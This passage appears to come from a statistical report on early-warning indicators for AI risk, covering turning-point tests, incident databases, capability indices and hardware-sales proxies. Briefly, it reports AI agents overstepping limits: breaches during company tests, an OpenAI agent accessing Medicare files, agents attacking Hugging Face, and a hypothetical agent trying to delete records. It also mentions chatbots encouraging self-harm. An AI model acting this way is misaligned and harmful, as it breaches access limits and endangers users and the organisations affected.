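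Another option is to test shorter periods and add up the hits, much as Donges and colleagues added up coincidences across countries. The rates then have to be constant only within each period. Splitting the 120-month example in half and adding up the hits gives the same p-value as before, 0.056. The split dates should come from something other than the leads, such as a known change in data collection. An indicator turn just before a split should still count as a hit if the target turns soon after the split.

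Both methods depend on how finely the analyst tracks the changing rate. If she uses a single rate for the whole record, she ignores the bunching, and the false link still looks significant (p = 0.019). With two rates, it is no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056). But if she estimated a separate rate for every few months, each simulated indicator would turn at almost the same times as the real one and score about as many hits, so even a strong real link would look like chance.

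Local shifting, or *jitter*, has the same trade-off but doesn't require an explicit estimate of the rate. The analyst moves each indicator turn by a random amount within a fixed range, counts the hits, and repeats. This keeps slow changes in the rate but breaks up close links between individual turns. The method comes from research on nerve cells. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* notes that it assumes shared changes in rate are slow compared with the coincidences of interest.

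For example, suppose five target turns each follow an indicator turn by three months, and the pairs are so far apart that a shifted indicator turn can match only its original target turn. With a six-month window, the p-value is the chance that all five pairs still match after shifting.

| Largest shift (months) | Chance that a shifted turn still matches | Chance that all five still match |
|---|---|---|
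| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

A three-month limit can't break any of the matches, so the test could never detect this link. A 12-month limit is long enough to detect it and would keep most of the contrast between the quiet first half and the busy second half. A 60-month limit would erase most of that contrast and bring the false link back. The limit should be longer than the coincidence window but shorter than the time over which the rates change, which is impossible if the rates change within a few months.

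Redrawing each turn at random within a fixed block of time, such as two years, is safer than shifting it around its own date. If turns occur independently and at a constant rate within each block, the real dates are no different from another random draw, and the test is exact. Shifting turns around their own dates puts the real series at the centre of its artificial versions, which can produce too many false positives. With either method, the analyst should discard any draw that breaks the dating rule's minimum spacing.

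Records from several independent systems would make all this easier. Yuan and Shou point out that an analyst could then compare each series with its own partner and with the partners from other systems. For example, if the indicator's turning points in one country matched the target's turning points in other countries as often as those in its own, the cause would probably be a change in rate common to all the countries. This comparison isn't possible with only one record of each series, and *Kernel-based joint independence tests for multivariate stationary and non-stationary time series* assumes stationarity in that case.

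### A lead that changes over time

An indicator's lead can hold for years and then lengthen, shrink or disappear. Suppose an indicator leads six target turns by 4, 5, 4, 10, 11 and 10 months, with the other figures unchanged from the original example. A six-month window catches only three of the six turns, and the p-value is 0.33. A 12-month window catches all six, but chance hits are then so common that the p-value is 0.034. If the lead had stayed at four or five months, a six-month window would have caught all six, with a p-value of about 0.001.

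With the lead profile, the test can't distinguish between an indicator that switched from leading to lagging and one that was never related to the target. If leads of 5, 6 and 4 months are followed by lags of 5, 6 and 4, the total is zero and the p-value is above 0.5.

In *Symmetric thermal optimal path and time-dependent lead-lag relationship*, Meng, Xu and colleagues (2014) found that the lead switched between interest rates and house prices in the UK and the US. From 1991 until the crisis of 2006–07, changes in interest rates came after changes in house prices. Rates began to lead prices only some time after 2008.

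Their method estimates a separate lead for each date. It puts both series on the same scale and builds a grid of the differences between every value of one and every value of the other. It looks for a path across the grid that keeps the differences small and never moves backwards in time. The path's distance from the diagonal at each date gives the lead. Because noise can easily distort a single best path, the method averages over many paths and gives more weight to those with smaller differences.

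To check the result, Meng and colleagues calculate how often random series with similar properties would produce as good a path. They also line up the two series using the estimated leads and test whether their correlation is significant. The first check is more convincing because the method picks paths that make the two series look alike. Meng and colleagues had also found that an earlier test often missed real leads. The method uses every value, so it has far more data than a list of turning points, but like a regression it may fit poorly at the turns.

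A simpler approach is a *rolling estimate*, which recalculates the lead over a moving stretch of the record. For Connecticut's old leading index, the leads at successive turns in employment were 10, 6, 7, 3, 3, 0 and 9 months. The median of each run of three successive leads starts at 7, falls to 6 and then to 3, and stays there.

There is only weak evidence that the lead halved in the late 1970s. Successive medians share two of their three leads, so even random leads would produce a fairly smooth line. Of the 35 ways to choose three of the seven leads, 3 give a total at least as high as the first three's 23 months, so the p-value under random ordering is 0.09. This p-value is too low, because the dividing point was chosen after looking at the data.

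Leads also vary a lot from one turn to the next. For Connecticut's new index, their standard deviation was about five months, so the difference between the averages of two separate groups of three leads would have a standard error of about four months. The average lead would have to change by about eight months to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, or by about 11 if the analyst also had to estimate the standard deviation from those six leads. The new index's median lead was only ten months, so a rolling estimate might not clearly show the loss of most of that lead.

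## AI incident and capability series as targets

An early-warning indicator for AI could target a series of incident counts or a series of capability scores. Incident counts are closer to what most people worry about, but they depend heavily on who reports incidents and who collects the reports. Researchers build capability scores more carefully, but the scores change only when a company releases a model. Both series are short and have few turning points.

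### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of reports, mostly news articles. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the database's short definition of an incident: "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." The database had been public for two years by then, but its usual annual series starts in 2012, so contributors must have gathered the reports for roughly the first eight years after the fact.

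Each entry covers one event and can hold many articles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports as of October 2025. People submit articles, and editors decide whether they describe a new incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), one prolific submitter said they stopped looking for articles on an incident when they found nothing new or ran out of time.

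AIID lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. RockCyber, a security consultancy, puts the 2024 rise at 56.4 per cent, which implies 149 incidents in 2023. The count rose by a further 55 per cent in 2025, so neither the level nor the growth rate shows a turning point. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database keeps revising past years, so these figures may still change.

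The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and mostly automatic system, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news. In mid-September 2026, the front page of the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. Some of the hazards are only opinions, such as a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts and an argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. Help Net Security reported a monthly count of 435 incidents at the start of 2026 and an average above 300 over recent months.

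The OECD adopted the language models in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries to match. Until it finishes, AIM has less than two years of consistently labelled entries.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort AIID's incidents by type and severity, so its totals rise and fall with AIID's and it does not count as a third series. The labels are also uncertain. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two expert reviewers rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement scored only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team plans to relabel the whole database with a newer model, after which a series of severe incidents could have different turning points from the same series downloaded before the change.

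### Why counts can rise when risk does not

The expected number of recorded incidents is the amount of AI use, times the harm per use, times the share of harms that reach the database. The count can therefore rise by 55 per cent with no change in harm per use, for example if use grows by 41 per cent and the recorded share grows by 10 per cent.

Mengesha and colleagues give an example of how far incident counts and harm can diverge, using conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, US users who raised suicide or self-harm. AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. The researchers' estimate of the number of such conversations, based on user numbers, web traffic and OpenAI's figures, rose only 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million. AIM had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and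 general articles about the trend, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

AIM produces duplicates because it attaches new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles, which might cover a lawsuit or an inquiry, are likely to become separate entries. AIID's editors have instructions to avoid this, so the same scandal can produce one entry in AIID and several in AIM.

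Press attention also distorts the counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, warns that incident reports rise when AI gets more public attention, which creates a false correlation between reports and growth in AI use. It suggests that a second bias is stronger, in which individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. An indicator that follows public excitement about AI could therefore appear to lead incidents when it only leads news coverage. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using this share adjusts for some of the growth in attention, but a boom in business stories about AI would also lower it.

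Collection effort can change just as quickly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that AIID added 148 entries from May to July 2026. Atherton's earlier roundups cover 101 entries for the previous autumn and 108 for the winter, which leaves 109 for February to April. Atherton, who edits the entries, warns that the latest batch partly reflects searches through older reporting, so the jump to 148 may not mean that incidents accelerated. The dates in his list confirm that many of the incidents are older. Only 56 of the 148 are dated May to July 2026, while 53 date from before 2026, including two from 2020, and four have no date.

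Sorting by incident date does not solve the problem. Of the 56 recent incidents, 28 fall in May, 13 in June and 15 in July, but the peak in May may partly reflect how the incidents were collected. Eight of the May incidents concern Kosovo, where Atherton had deliberately searched for incidents, and those from later months had had less time to be recorded. Some dates are probably placeholders too, since 18 of the 144 dated entries fall on the first of a month, almost four times as many as expected by chance.

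### Dividing by use

Dividing the count by a measure of use removes one of the three factors. Aviation safety statistics use this method, and the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

In the chatbot example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. On these estimates, the share with a bad response fell from 60 to 33 per cent, even though the number of bad responses rose. But the researchers calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate based on OpenAI's published tests, so the share is just the failure rate they started with. Their conclusion that chatbots became safer per use therefore depends on those tests and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace.

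A poor measure of use can also add false turning points to the incident rate. If risk and true exposure stay constant while the measure doubles and then falls back, the calculated rate halves and then recovers, forming a trough.

Abraham and colleagues had to use a rough measure for deepfakes. They counted the stars users had given eight deepfake projects on the software-sharing site GitHub, halved each star's weight every 24 months, and adjusted for online searches for "deepfake". The raw count surged in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022. An indicator that turned in September 2022 would therefore lead the raw series but trail the adjusted one by six months.

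The choice of divisor matters even more if the candidate indicator is related to use. If hardware orders lead to more use, they will tend to come before a fall in incidents per use, simply because use is in the denominator.

### A check against compulsory reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's monthly collisions with AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was 0.12. It rose to 0.20 when they allowed for a two-month delay in AIID, but no delay of up to six months gave a statistically significant correlation.

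Some of this mismatch arises because the two series cover different events. AIID includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, while the state's record includes minor collisions that no newspaper would report. Still, an analyst who used AIID in place of the state's record would learn very little about when collisions rose or fell.

The researchers also searched both series for abrupt shifts. They found three in AIID (February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024) and five in the state's record (April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024). Two of the three AIID dates also appear in the state's record. If a shift could fall in any month, at least two dates would match by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

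However, every date on both lists falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the program probably tested only every fifth month. That leaves 14 possible dates, and at least two would match by chance 27 per cent of the time. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of a link. Dates five months apart are also too widely spaced to measure a lead of a few months.

For December 2020 to November 2024, the researchers could calculate incidents per million miles driven. This rate fell slightly, while the number of incidents was flat. They conclude that more driving, not greater risk, explains the volume of incidents. The fall in the rate had a p-value of 0.27, so the data are also consistent with no change.

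### When incidents happen and when people learn of them

Four security incidents in 2026 show how much the choice of date matters.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April | 30 July |
| Breach during a test of Google's Gemini | May | September |
| OpenAI agent's access to Australian Medicare files | June | September |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July |

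The attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, happened last but became public first. Hugging Face disclosed it within days, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's breaches began more than three months before their disclosure.

One of these incidents began each month from April to July, but two were disclosed in July, none in August and two in September. A candidate indicator that turned upward in June would therefore lag the first incident by two months if an analyst counts incidents by start date, but lead it by one month if she counts them by disclosure date.

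The delay lengthens every measured lead, and it varies too much for an analyst to correct by subtracting a constant. It averaged 170 days for self-driving incidents in AIID, while the median for deepfakes after 2021 was one day. The typical delay can also change over time. If it shrank from four months to one, an indicator's measured lead would shrink by three months even if the real lead stayed the same. New reporting laws may not help much, because those in California and New York cover only a handful of developers and the most serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires publication.

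The databases sometimes give different dates for the same incident. AIID dates the Hugging Face attack to 11 July, but one AIM entry that covers it is dated 4 September, 55 days later. That entry also includes the misuse of a public wiki and a separate copyright lawsuit.

One disclosure can also prompt others, because companies search their own records and journalists ask about similar cases. The order of the 2026 disclosures is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Collecting incidents certainly has the same effect. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases, and the batch included 15 entries about Kosovo. Such bursts violate the simple coincidence formula's assumption of independence.

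### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A *benchmark* is a standard test for AI systems. Most are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model with capability C gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

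score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The number a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the available results. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. Because all the values are fitted together, new results can change old scores. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.3 in one edition of the index and 142.7 in a later one.

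Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, estimates that the best score on the index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year earlier. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The two estimates start at different dates, so the small difference between them is not a sign of a slowdown. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. The index therefore has one plausible trend break and no clear second one.

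The date of that break is less certain than the growth rate. The best score changes only when a company releases a better model, so a monthly series stays flat and then jumps. If each new leading model adds two points, the monthly changes at the estimated growth rates would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, while the break raised average monthly growth by only about 0.6 points. Bai's formula, from the section on dating, would then place the break within about 29 months either side of the estimated date.

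That interval may be too wide because the formula treats monthly changes as independent, but a long wait for a release often ends in a bigger jump. Fitting a line to the scores themselves would account for this. Even so, the data can't date the break to a particular month. Release dates also depend on business and safety decisions, so a company that holds back a finished model can delay a turn in the index without any change in what its systems can do.

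### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

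The growth rate depends strongly on where the analyst starts, as the figures in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) make clear.

| Models released since | Doubling time (days) | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 131 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 89 | 4.1 |

The doubling times in this table are shorter for later start dates, which could reflect either a trend break in 2024 or a gradual acceleration with no break. The three figures also share data, because every row includes the models released since 2024. To claim a break, an analyst would have to show that a line with a bend fits better than a smooth curve, and there are few leading models for that comparison.

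METR then corrected the series in March 2026, cutting the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). A 20 per cent cut equals about four weeks of progress at the 89-day doubling time. If it applied only to the end of a two-year record, it would lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days. The acceleration remains after this correction, but a turning point that depended on the last few models might disappear.

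Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), for example, gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The 89-day figure is for tasks they complete half the time, so the longer doubling time does not show a slowdown.

### How a ceiling imitates a slowdown

METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set, and it gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours". An analyst who enters that as 16 will create a turning point in the data. For example, if the true horizon were 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach 24 hours in June, but recording it as 16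 would make growth appear to slow.

| Month | True horizon (hours) | Recorded horizon (hours) | Recorded growth over four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 12 | 12 | |
| June | 24 | 16 | 33% |
| October | 48 | 16 | 0% |

True growth is 100 per cent in each interval, but the recorded series appears to stall. Any indicator that fell in early 2026 would seem to have predicted the stall. The analyst should treat such values as lower bounds or end the series before the ceiling. If METR adds longer tasks, the series could jump because the ceiling has risen.

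Ordinary benchmark scores have the same problem. In Epoch's formula, going from 95 to 99 per cent on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 50 to 84 per cent, so steady progress looks like a slowdown near the top of the scale. Epoch's index corrects for this as long as harder benchmarks are available. But a nearly perfect score gives little information about capability, and a few errors in the answer key can then change the estimate a lot.

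Capability scores can also appear late. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 but didn't add it to the public chart until 8 May, about two months later.

### How many turning points are usable

Few changes in AI incident and capability series can serve as target turning points. The tests assume independence and stationarity, and also that every turning point has a known date and reflects what the analyst wants to predict.

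| Target series | Usable turning points | Main defect | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, all incidents | None | Use, reporting and collection all change; disclosures and searches come in bursts | Stationarity and independence |
| AIM | None | New method in November 2024; one event can become several entries | Stationarity and independence |
| AIID, deepfakes | One, in 2022 or 2023 | The adjustment for use moves the date by about a year | Known dates |
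| California collisions | Up to five | Coarse search for dates; mileage changes the count | Known dates; turns reflect risk |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | One, around April 2024 | Scores jump at releases | Known dates |
| METR's time horizon | At most one | The result depends on the start date, and scores reach a ceiling | Known dates and stationarity |

The California series has the most candidate turning points, but Abraham and colleagues link some of them to the pandemic and to the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise. Those shifts could be useful targets for predicting the number of collisions, but they are weak evidence about whether driving became more dangerous per mile, and much weaker evidence about AI in general.

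The breaks in the Epoch and METR capability series may be a single event, since both organizations test many of the same leading models. An indicator that turned before April 2024 would seem to lead both series, but counting that as two successes would be a mistake, as would counting AIID and the MIT tracker separately.

With one target turn, the lead profile cannot give a p-value below 0.5, however long the lead. The coincidence test does slightly better if the indicator rarely turns. In the earlier example, with 120 months and a six-month window, a single indicator turn had a 5 per cent chance of falling in the window by luck. But if the target's break could have come up to a year earlier or later, the window would have to widen to 30 months, which would raise that chance to 25 per cent.

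AIM's consistent record starts in November 2024, so a dating program that discards turns within six months of either end would have less than a year to search. A lead profile needs at least five target turns to fall below 0.05, and with only five, every lead must be positive. If an AI series turned as often as Connecticut's employment series, about once every 3.4 years, five turns would take 17 years.

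## Compute orders, job postings and other candidate indicators

A useful candidate indicator needs a plausible link to the target series and a record long enough to contain several turning points. Orders for computing hardware have a good link, but neither buyers nor sellers publish them in full, so analysts must use sales, forecasts and spending plans instead.

### From an order to a new model

NVIDIA designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI systems. An order for its chips can affect a capability index only after the chips are delivered and installed and a model trained on them is released.

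Ordered chips can take years to deliver. According to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Amazon's cloud business will install another 2 million NVIDIA processors between August 2026 and July 2028. Installation is much faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that large cloud companies got NVIDIA's newest systems, Vera Rubin, running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. But buyers also need somewhere to put the chips, and SiliconANGLE quotes NVIDIA's Jensen Huang as estimating that land, power and building shells are "often two to three years out".

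If delivery takes 3 to 24 months, and installation, training and testing take another eight, new models would appear 11 to 32 months after the order. The analyst would then need a lag of 11 months and a coincidence window of 21 months. In the earlier example, with 120 months and eight indicator turns, an unrelated indicator would have an 82 per cent chance of a hit at each target turn, so even six hits out of six would have a p-value of 0.30.

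Chip purchases also turn at different times from total computing power. If a company owns 100 units and buys 20, 25, 20, 15 and 20 more in successive quarters, its total rises to 120, 145, 165, 180 and 200. Purchases and the growth of the total both peak in the second quarter, but the total never falls. An analyst should therefore compare the level of chip purchases with the growth rate of a capability index rather than with the index's level.

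New chips affect incidents sooner than they affect capabilities, because companies can use them straight away to run existing models for more customers, and more use leads to more incidents.

### Five stand-ins for orders

| Series | What it measures | Frequency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's data-centre revenue | Hardware delivered | Quarterly | Comes after the order |
| NVIDIA's revenue guidance | The company's forecast for the next quarter | Quarterly | Tends to miss changes in growth |
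| NVIDIA's supply commitments | Its own orders to suppliers | Quarterly | Rise when contracts get longer |
| TSMC's revenue | Chips made for all its customers | Monthly | Includes chips for phones and cars |
| Cloud companies' planned capital spending | Intended spending on data centres and other assets | Updated quarterly, usually for a whole year | Includes land and buildings, and plans change |

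Revenue has the longest record. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) goes back to the company's 2015 fiscal year, which began in early 2014, and provides about 50 quarterly values. NVIDIA's quarters end in late January, April, July and October, so treating them as calendar quarters could misdate a turn by a month or two.

Guidance is available earlier but can be wrong about whether growth will rise or fall. In August 2026, NVIDIA forecast revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2 per cent, for the quarter to October. That implied growth of 12 per cent, down from 18 per cent in the previous quarter. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion and growth rose to 20 per cent, so an analyst who dated turns from the guidance would have recorded a slowdown that did not happen.

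The next forecast, $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, also implies growth of 12 per cent. But that quarter has an extra week, according to Tom's Hardware, so revenue per week would grow by only about 4 per cent.

NVIDIA's supply commitments are closer to an order book, although they record what it has promised to buy, not what customers have ordered. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion between April and July 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive, and Tom's Hardware reports $390 billion for October. Most of the latest increase came from multi-year memory contracts, and $118 billion of the total falls due after January 2028. If NVIDIA signs for three years of memory instead of one, those commitments can triple while its yearly purchases stay the same.

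TSMC, which makes most of NVIDIA's advanced chips, publishes revenue every month. An analyst could use these figures to date a turn more precisely than with quarterly ones, but a fall in demand for phone chips could look like a fall in demand for AI chips.

Spending plans extend furthest into the future. NVIDIA expects the five largest cloud companies to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. These are a supplier's forecasts of its own customers' spending, and annual figures cannot show the month in which spending turned.

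### The turning points in NVIDIA's revenue

NVIDIA's data-centre revenue has fallen in only two periods since 2016. In one of them, it fell from $792 million in the quarter to October 2018 (Tickergate, *NVIDIA (NVDA) Revenue & Revenue Breakdown*) to $634 million in the quarter to April 2019 (based on figures in Jon Peddie Research, *Nvidia's Q4 FY20 results*). *NVIDIA Taps New Growth Drivers in the Data Center Market* (Tayal, 2019) attributes the fall to several customers pausing their capital spending.

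The other fall lasted one quarter. Guru3D's *NVIDIA releases fourth quarter and fiscal year 2023 financial results* shows a drop of 6 per cent to $3.62 billion in the quarter to January 2023. Revenue then rose to $4.28 billion, above its earlier high of $3.83 billion, so that high is not a peak under the window rule with k = 2. The rule finds a trough in January 2023, but it is dropped because peaks and troughs must alternate and no peak separates it from the lower trough of 2019.

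The level of the series therefore has one usable peak and one usable trough. Both date from when quarterly revenue was less than 1 per cent of what it is now.

Growth rates have more turns. The recent figures come from the revenue table that NVIDIA published in August 2026 and from Tom's Hardware.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 35.6 | 16% |
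| April 2025 | 39.1 | 10% |
| July 2025 | 41.1 | 5% |
| October 2025 | 51.2 | 25% |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 22% |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 21% |
| July 2026 | 89.0 | 18% |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | 21% |

With k = 2, growth reached a trough in July 2025 and a peak one quarter later. A rule that required each phase to last at least five months would discard both turning points.

The timing of troughs in NVIDIA's revenue growth is very weak evidence that this series leads the trend break in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Growth reached a trough in the quarter to January 2023, about 15 months before the estimated break in April 2024, which is a believable delay between buying chips and releasing better models. But it also reached troughs around January 2019, January 2021 and July 2025. A date picked at random between the first and last of these four troughs had a 58 per cent chance of falling within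 15 months after one. The date of the break is also uncertain, which weakens the evidence further.

More detailed figures might help separate different kinds of customer, but they are less stable. NVIDIA divides its data-centre revenue between "hyperscale" customers, meaning the largest cloud and internet companies, and everyone else. In the table published after the April 2026 quarter, sales to everyone else had a peak in the quarter to April 2025. Three months after publishing that table, NVIDIA moved one customer into the hyperscale group and recalculated earlier quarters, which removed the peak and created a trough in the quarter to October 2025. Total data-centre revenue was the same in both tables.

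### Why chip sales and training can diverge

During a shortage, NVIDIA's revenue reflects how much it can supply, which may differ greatly from how much customers want. In the next example, the supplier can ship at most 100 units a quarter.

| Quarter | New orders | Shipments | Unfilled orders at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 130 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 90 | 100 | 50 |
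| 5 | 80 | 100 | 30 |
| 6 | 80 | 100 | 10 |
| 7 | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Orders peak in quarter 2, but shipments do not fall until quarter 7. An analyst who saw only revenue would lose more than a year of warning. Without a shortage, shipments would have fallen as soon as orders did. The delay therefore depends on the size of the order backlog, which outsiders usually don't know.

In August 2026, NVIDIA forecast revenue growth of about 70 per cent for its next fiscal year. It said that customers' forecasts pointed to faster growth, but expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. By November it had raised its forecast to 75 per cent, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity, so the increase reflects supply as well as demand.

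Price changes also make chip sales a poor measure of added data-centre capacity. NVIDIA estimates its revenue from each gigawatt of capacity at roughly $18 billion for its Hopper chips, $25 billion for the next generation, Blackwell, and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, so $100 billion of sales equips 5.6 gigawatts with Hopper but only 2.5 with Vera Rubin. Gigawatts are not a good measure of computing power either, since newer chips do more work with the same electricity. NVIDIA claims a thirtyfold gain in throughput per megawatt between Blackwell and Vera Rubin. To measure computing power, an analyst would need the number of chips of each type, weighted by their performance.

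NVIDIA also plans to raise prices in early 2027 to cover the cost of scarce memory. It has been honouring existing orders at the old prices, so the price increase will reach revenue some time after costs went up. Revenue growth could then accelerate without any increase in the number of chips sold.

Export controls can also make NVIDIA's revenue a less reliable indicator of AI progress. Its licensed sales of Hopper chips to China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and its forecasts include no sales of data-centre chips to China. If the US government changed its licensing rules, revenue could jump or fall regardless of progress in AI. NVIDIA's figures also exclude Chinese companies that switch to domestic chips, even though those companies continue to train models.

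Finally, NVIDIA's revenue table doesn't separate chips for training from chips for *inference* (running a finished model for users). If total sales rise from 100 to 150 while training's share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, training sales stay at 60. The two uses can also move in opposite directions. DataCentreNews UK reports that in early 2019, growth in inference sales partly offset the slowdown in purchases by large customers. Total sales are therefore a better candidate for predicting AI use, and through it the number of incidents, than capability.

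### Job postings

A company that plans to build larger AI systems usually advertises for researchers and engineers before they start work, so a turn in such postings could come before a turn in capability. More postings for people who install AI systems in banks or hospitals could instead be followed by wider use and, as a result, more incidents.

An analyst must separate both groups from postings that only mention AI. A marketing job that asks for experience with chatbots contains the keyword but adds nothing to research. If employers start adding "AI skills" to ordinary advertisements, a keyword count will rise even if nobody hires another researcher. Counting job titles, or the duties in each posting, would be slower but closer to the proposed route.

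Much of the public data on job postings comes from the job site Indeed and from Lightcast, a company that collects online vacancies and supplies figures to Stanford University's AI Index. The AI Index comes out yearly, so it cannot show a lead of a few months. Indeed's public index of all job postings is updated more often, but it begins in February 2020, just before the pandemic caused a collapse and recovery in hiring that had little to do with AI. AI companies also list vacancies on their own websites, but only current ones, so an analyst who wants a history has to save copies regularly or find someone who did.

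Reposting can inflate any count of job postings. If an employer advertises one job for six months and renews the listing each month, a program that counts new listings records six vacancies. The count then rises when jobs become harder to fill, even if employers want no more staff. Counting postings with the same employer, title and location only once reduces the problem, but it misses real vacancies when a company is hiring ten people for the same role.

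Interest rates affect hiring throughout the economy. Dividing AI postings by all postings removes some of this effect but can introduce a different distortion. Suppose a site has 2,000 AI postings out of 100,000, or 2 per cent. If higher interest rates cut the total to 80,000 and AI postings stay at 2,000, their share rises to 2.5 per cent, and the analyst would record an upturn in AI hiring even though it was flat.

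### Help-wanted advertising in Connecticut

Before online job sites, economists counted help-wanted advertisements. Banerji and colleagues included an index of Hartford advertisements in Connecticut's leading employment index.

| Turn in employment | Lead of help-wanted advertising (months) |
|---|---|
| December 1969, peak | 1 |
| October 1971, trough | 0 |
| May 1974, peak | 10 |
| November 1975, trough | −4 |
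| March 1980, peak | 6 |
| January 1983, trough | 3 |
| April 1988, peak | 10 |
| February 1992, trough | 2 |
| **Median** | **2.5** |

Although job advertisements feed directly into hiring, their median lead was only two and a half months, half the five months an analyst would have to wait to confirm a turn with the usual monthly window rule. The lead profile is also weak. Of the 256 combinations of signs, 14 have a total at least as high as that of the actual leads, for a p-value of 0.055. The p-value for a lead of more than one month is 0.11.

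Job advertising led all four peaks, by a median of eight months. At troughs its median lead was only one month, and it once turned four months late. This may be because employers stop advertising well before they cut staff but hire quickly once they start advertising again. The national vacancy series had the same weakness at troughs.

Help-wanted advertising was the index's only component with no extra turns. An indicator with a short lead and few false alarms might still be useful to someone who can react within weeks.

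The same tables support the concern about interest rates. Inverted bond yields, in which a fall counts as a rise, turned before help-wanted advertising at all seven employment turns for which both series have a date, with a median lead of 14 months. Borrowing costs may therefore have affected both advertising and employment, and advertising first.

The study also shows how proposed indicators can fail before anyone puts them in an index. Neither a survey of employers' optimism nor the ratio of help-wanted advertising to the number of unemployed people had a clear lead. Data on new businesses began only in 1996 and were too noisy. Many AI series also have short histories and too much noise.

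### Near misses and AI's share of AI research

Some candidates, such as near misses, have fewer steps between indicator and target. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when an AI agent tries to delete a company's records and fails because it lacks permission. The same weakness could cause real damage on the next attempt, so a rise in near misses might come before a rise in incidents.

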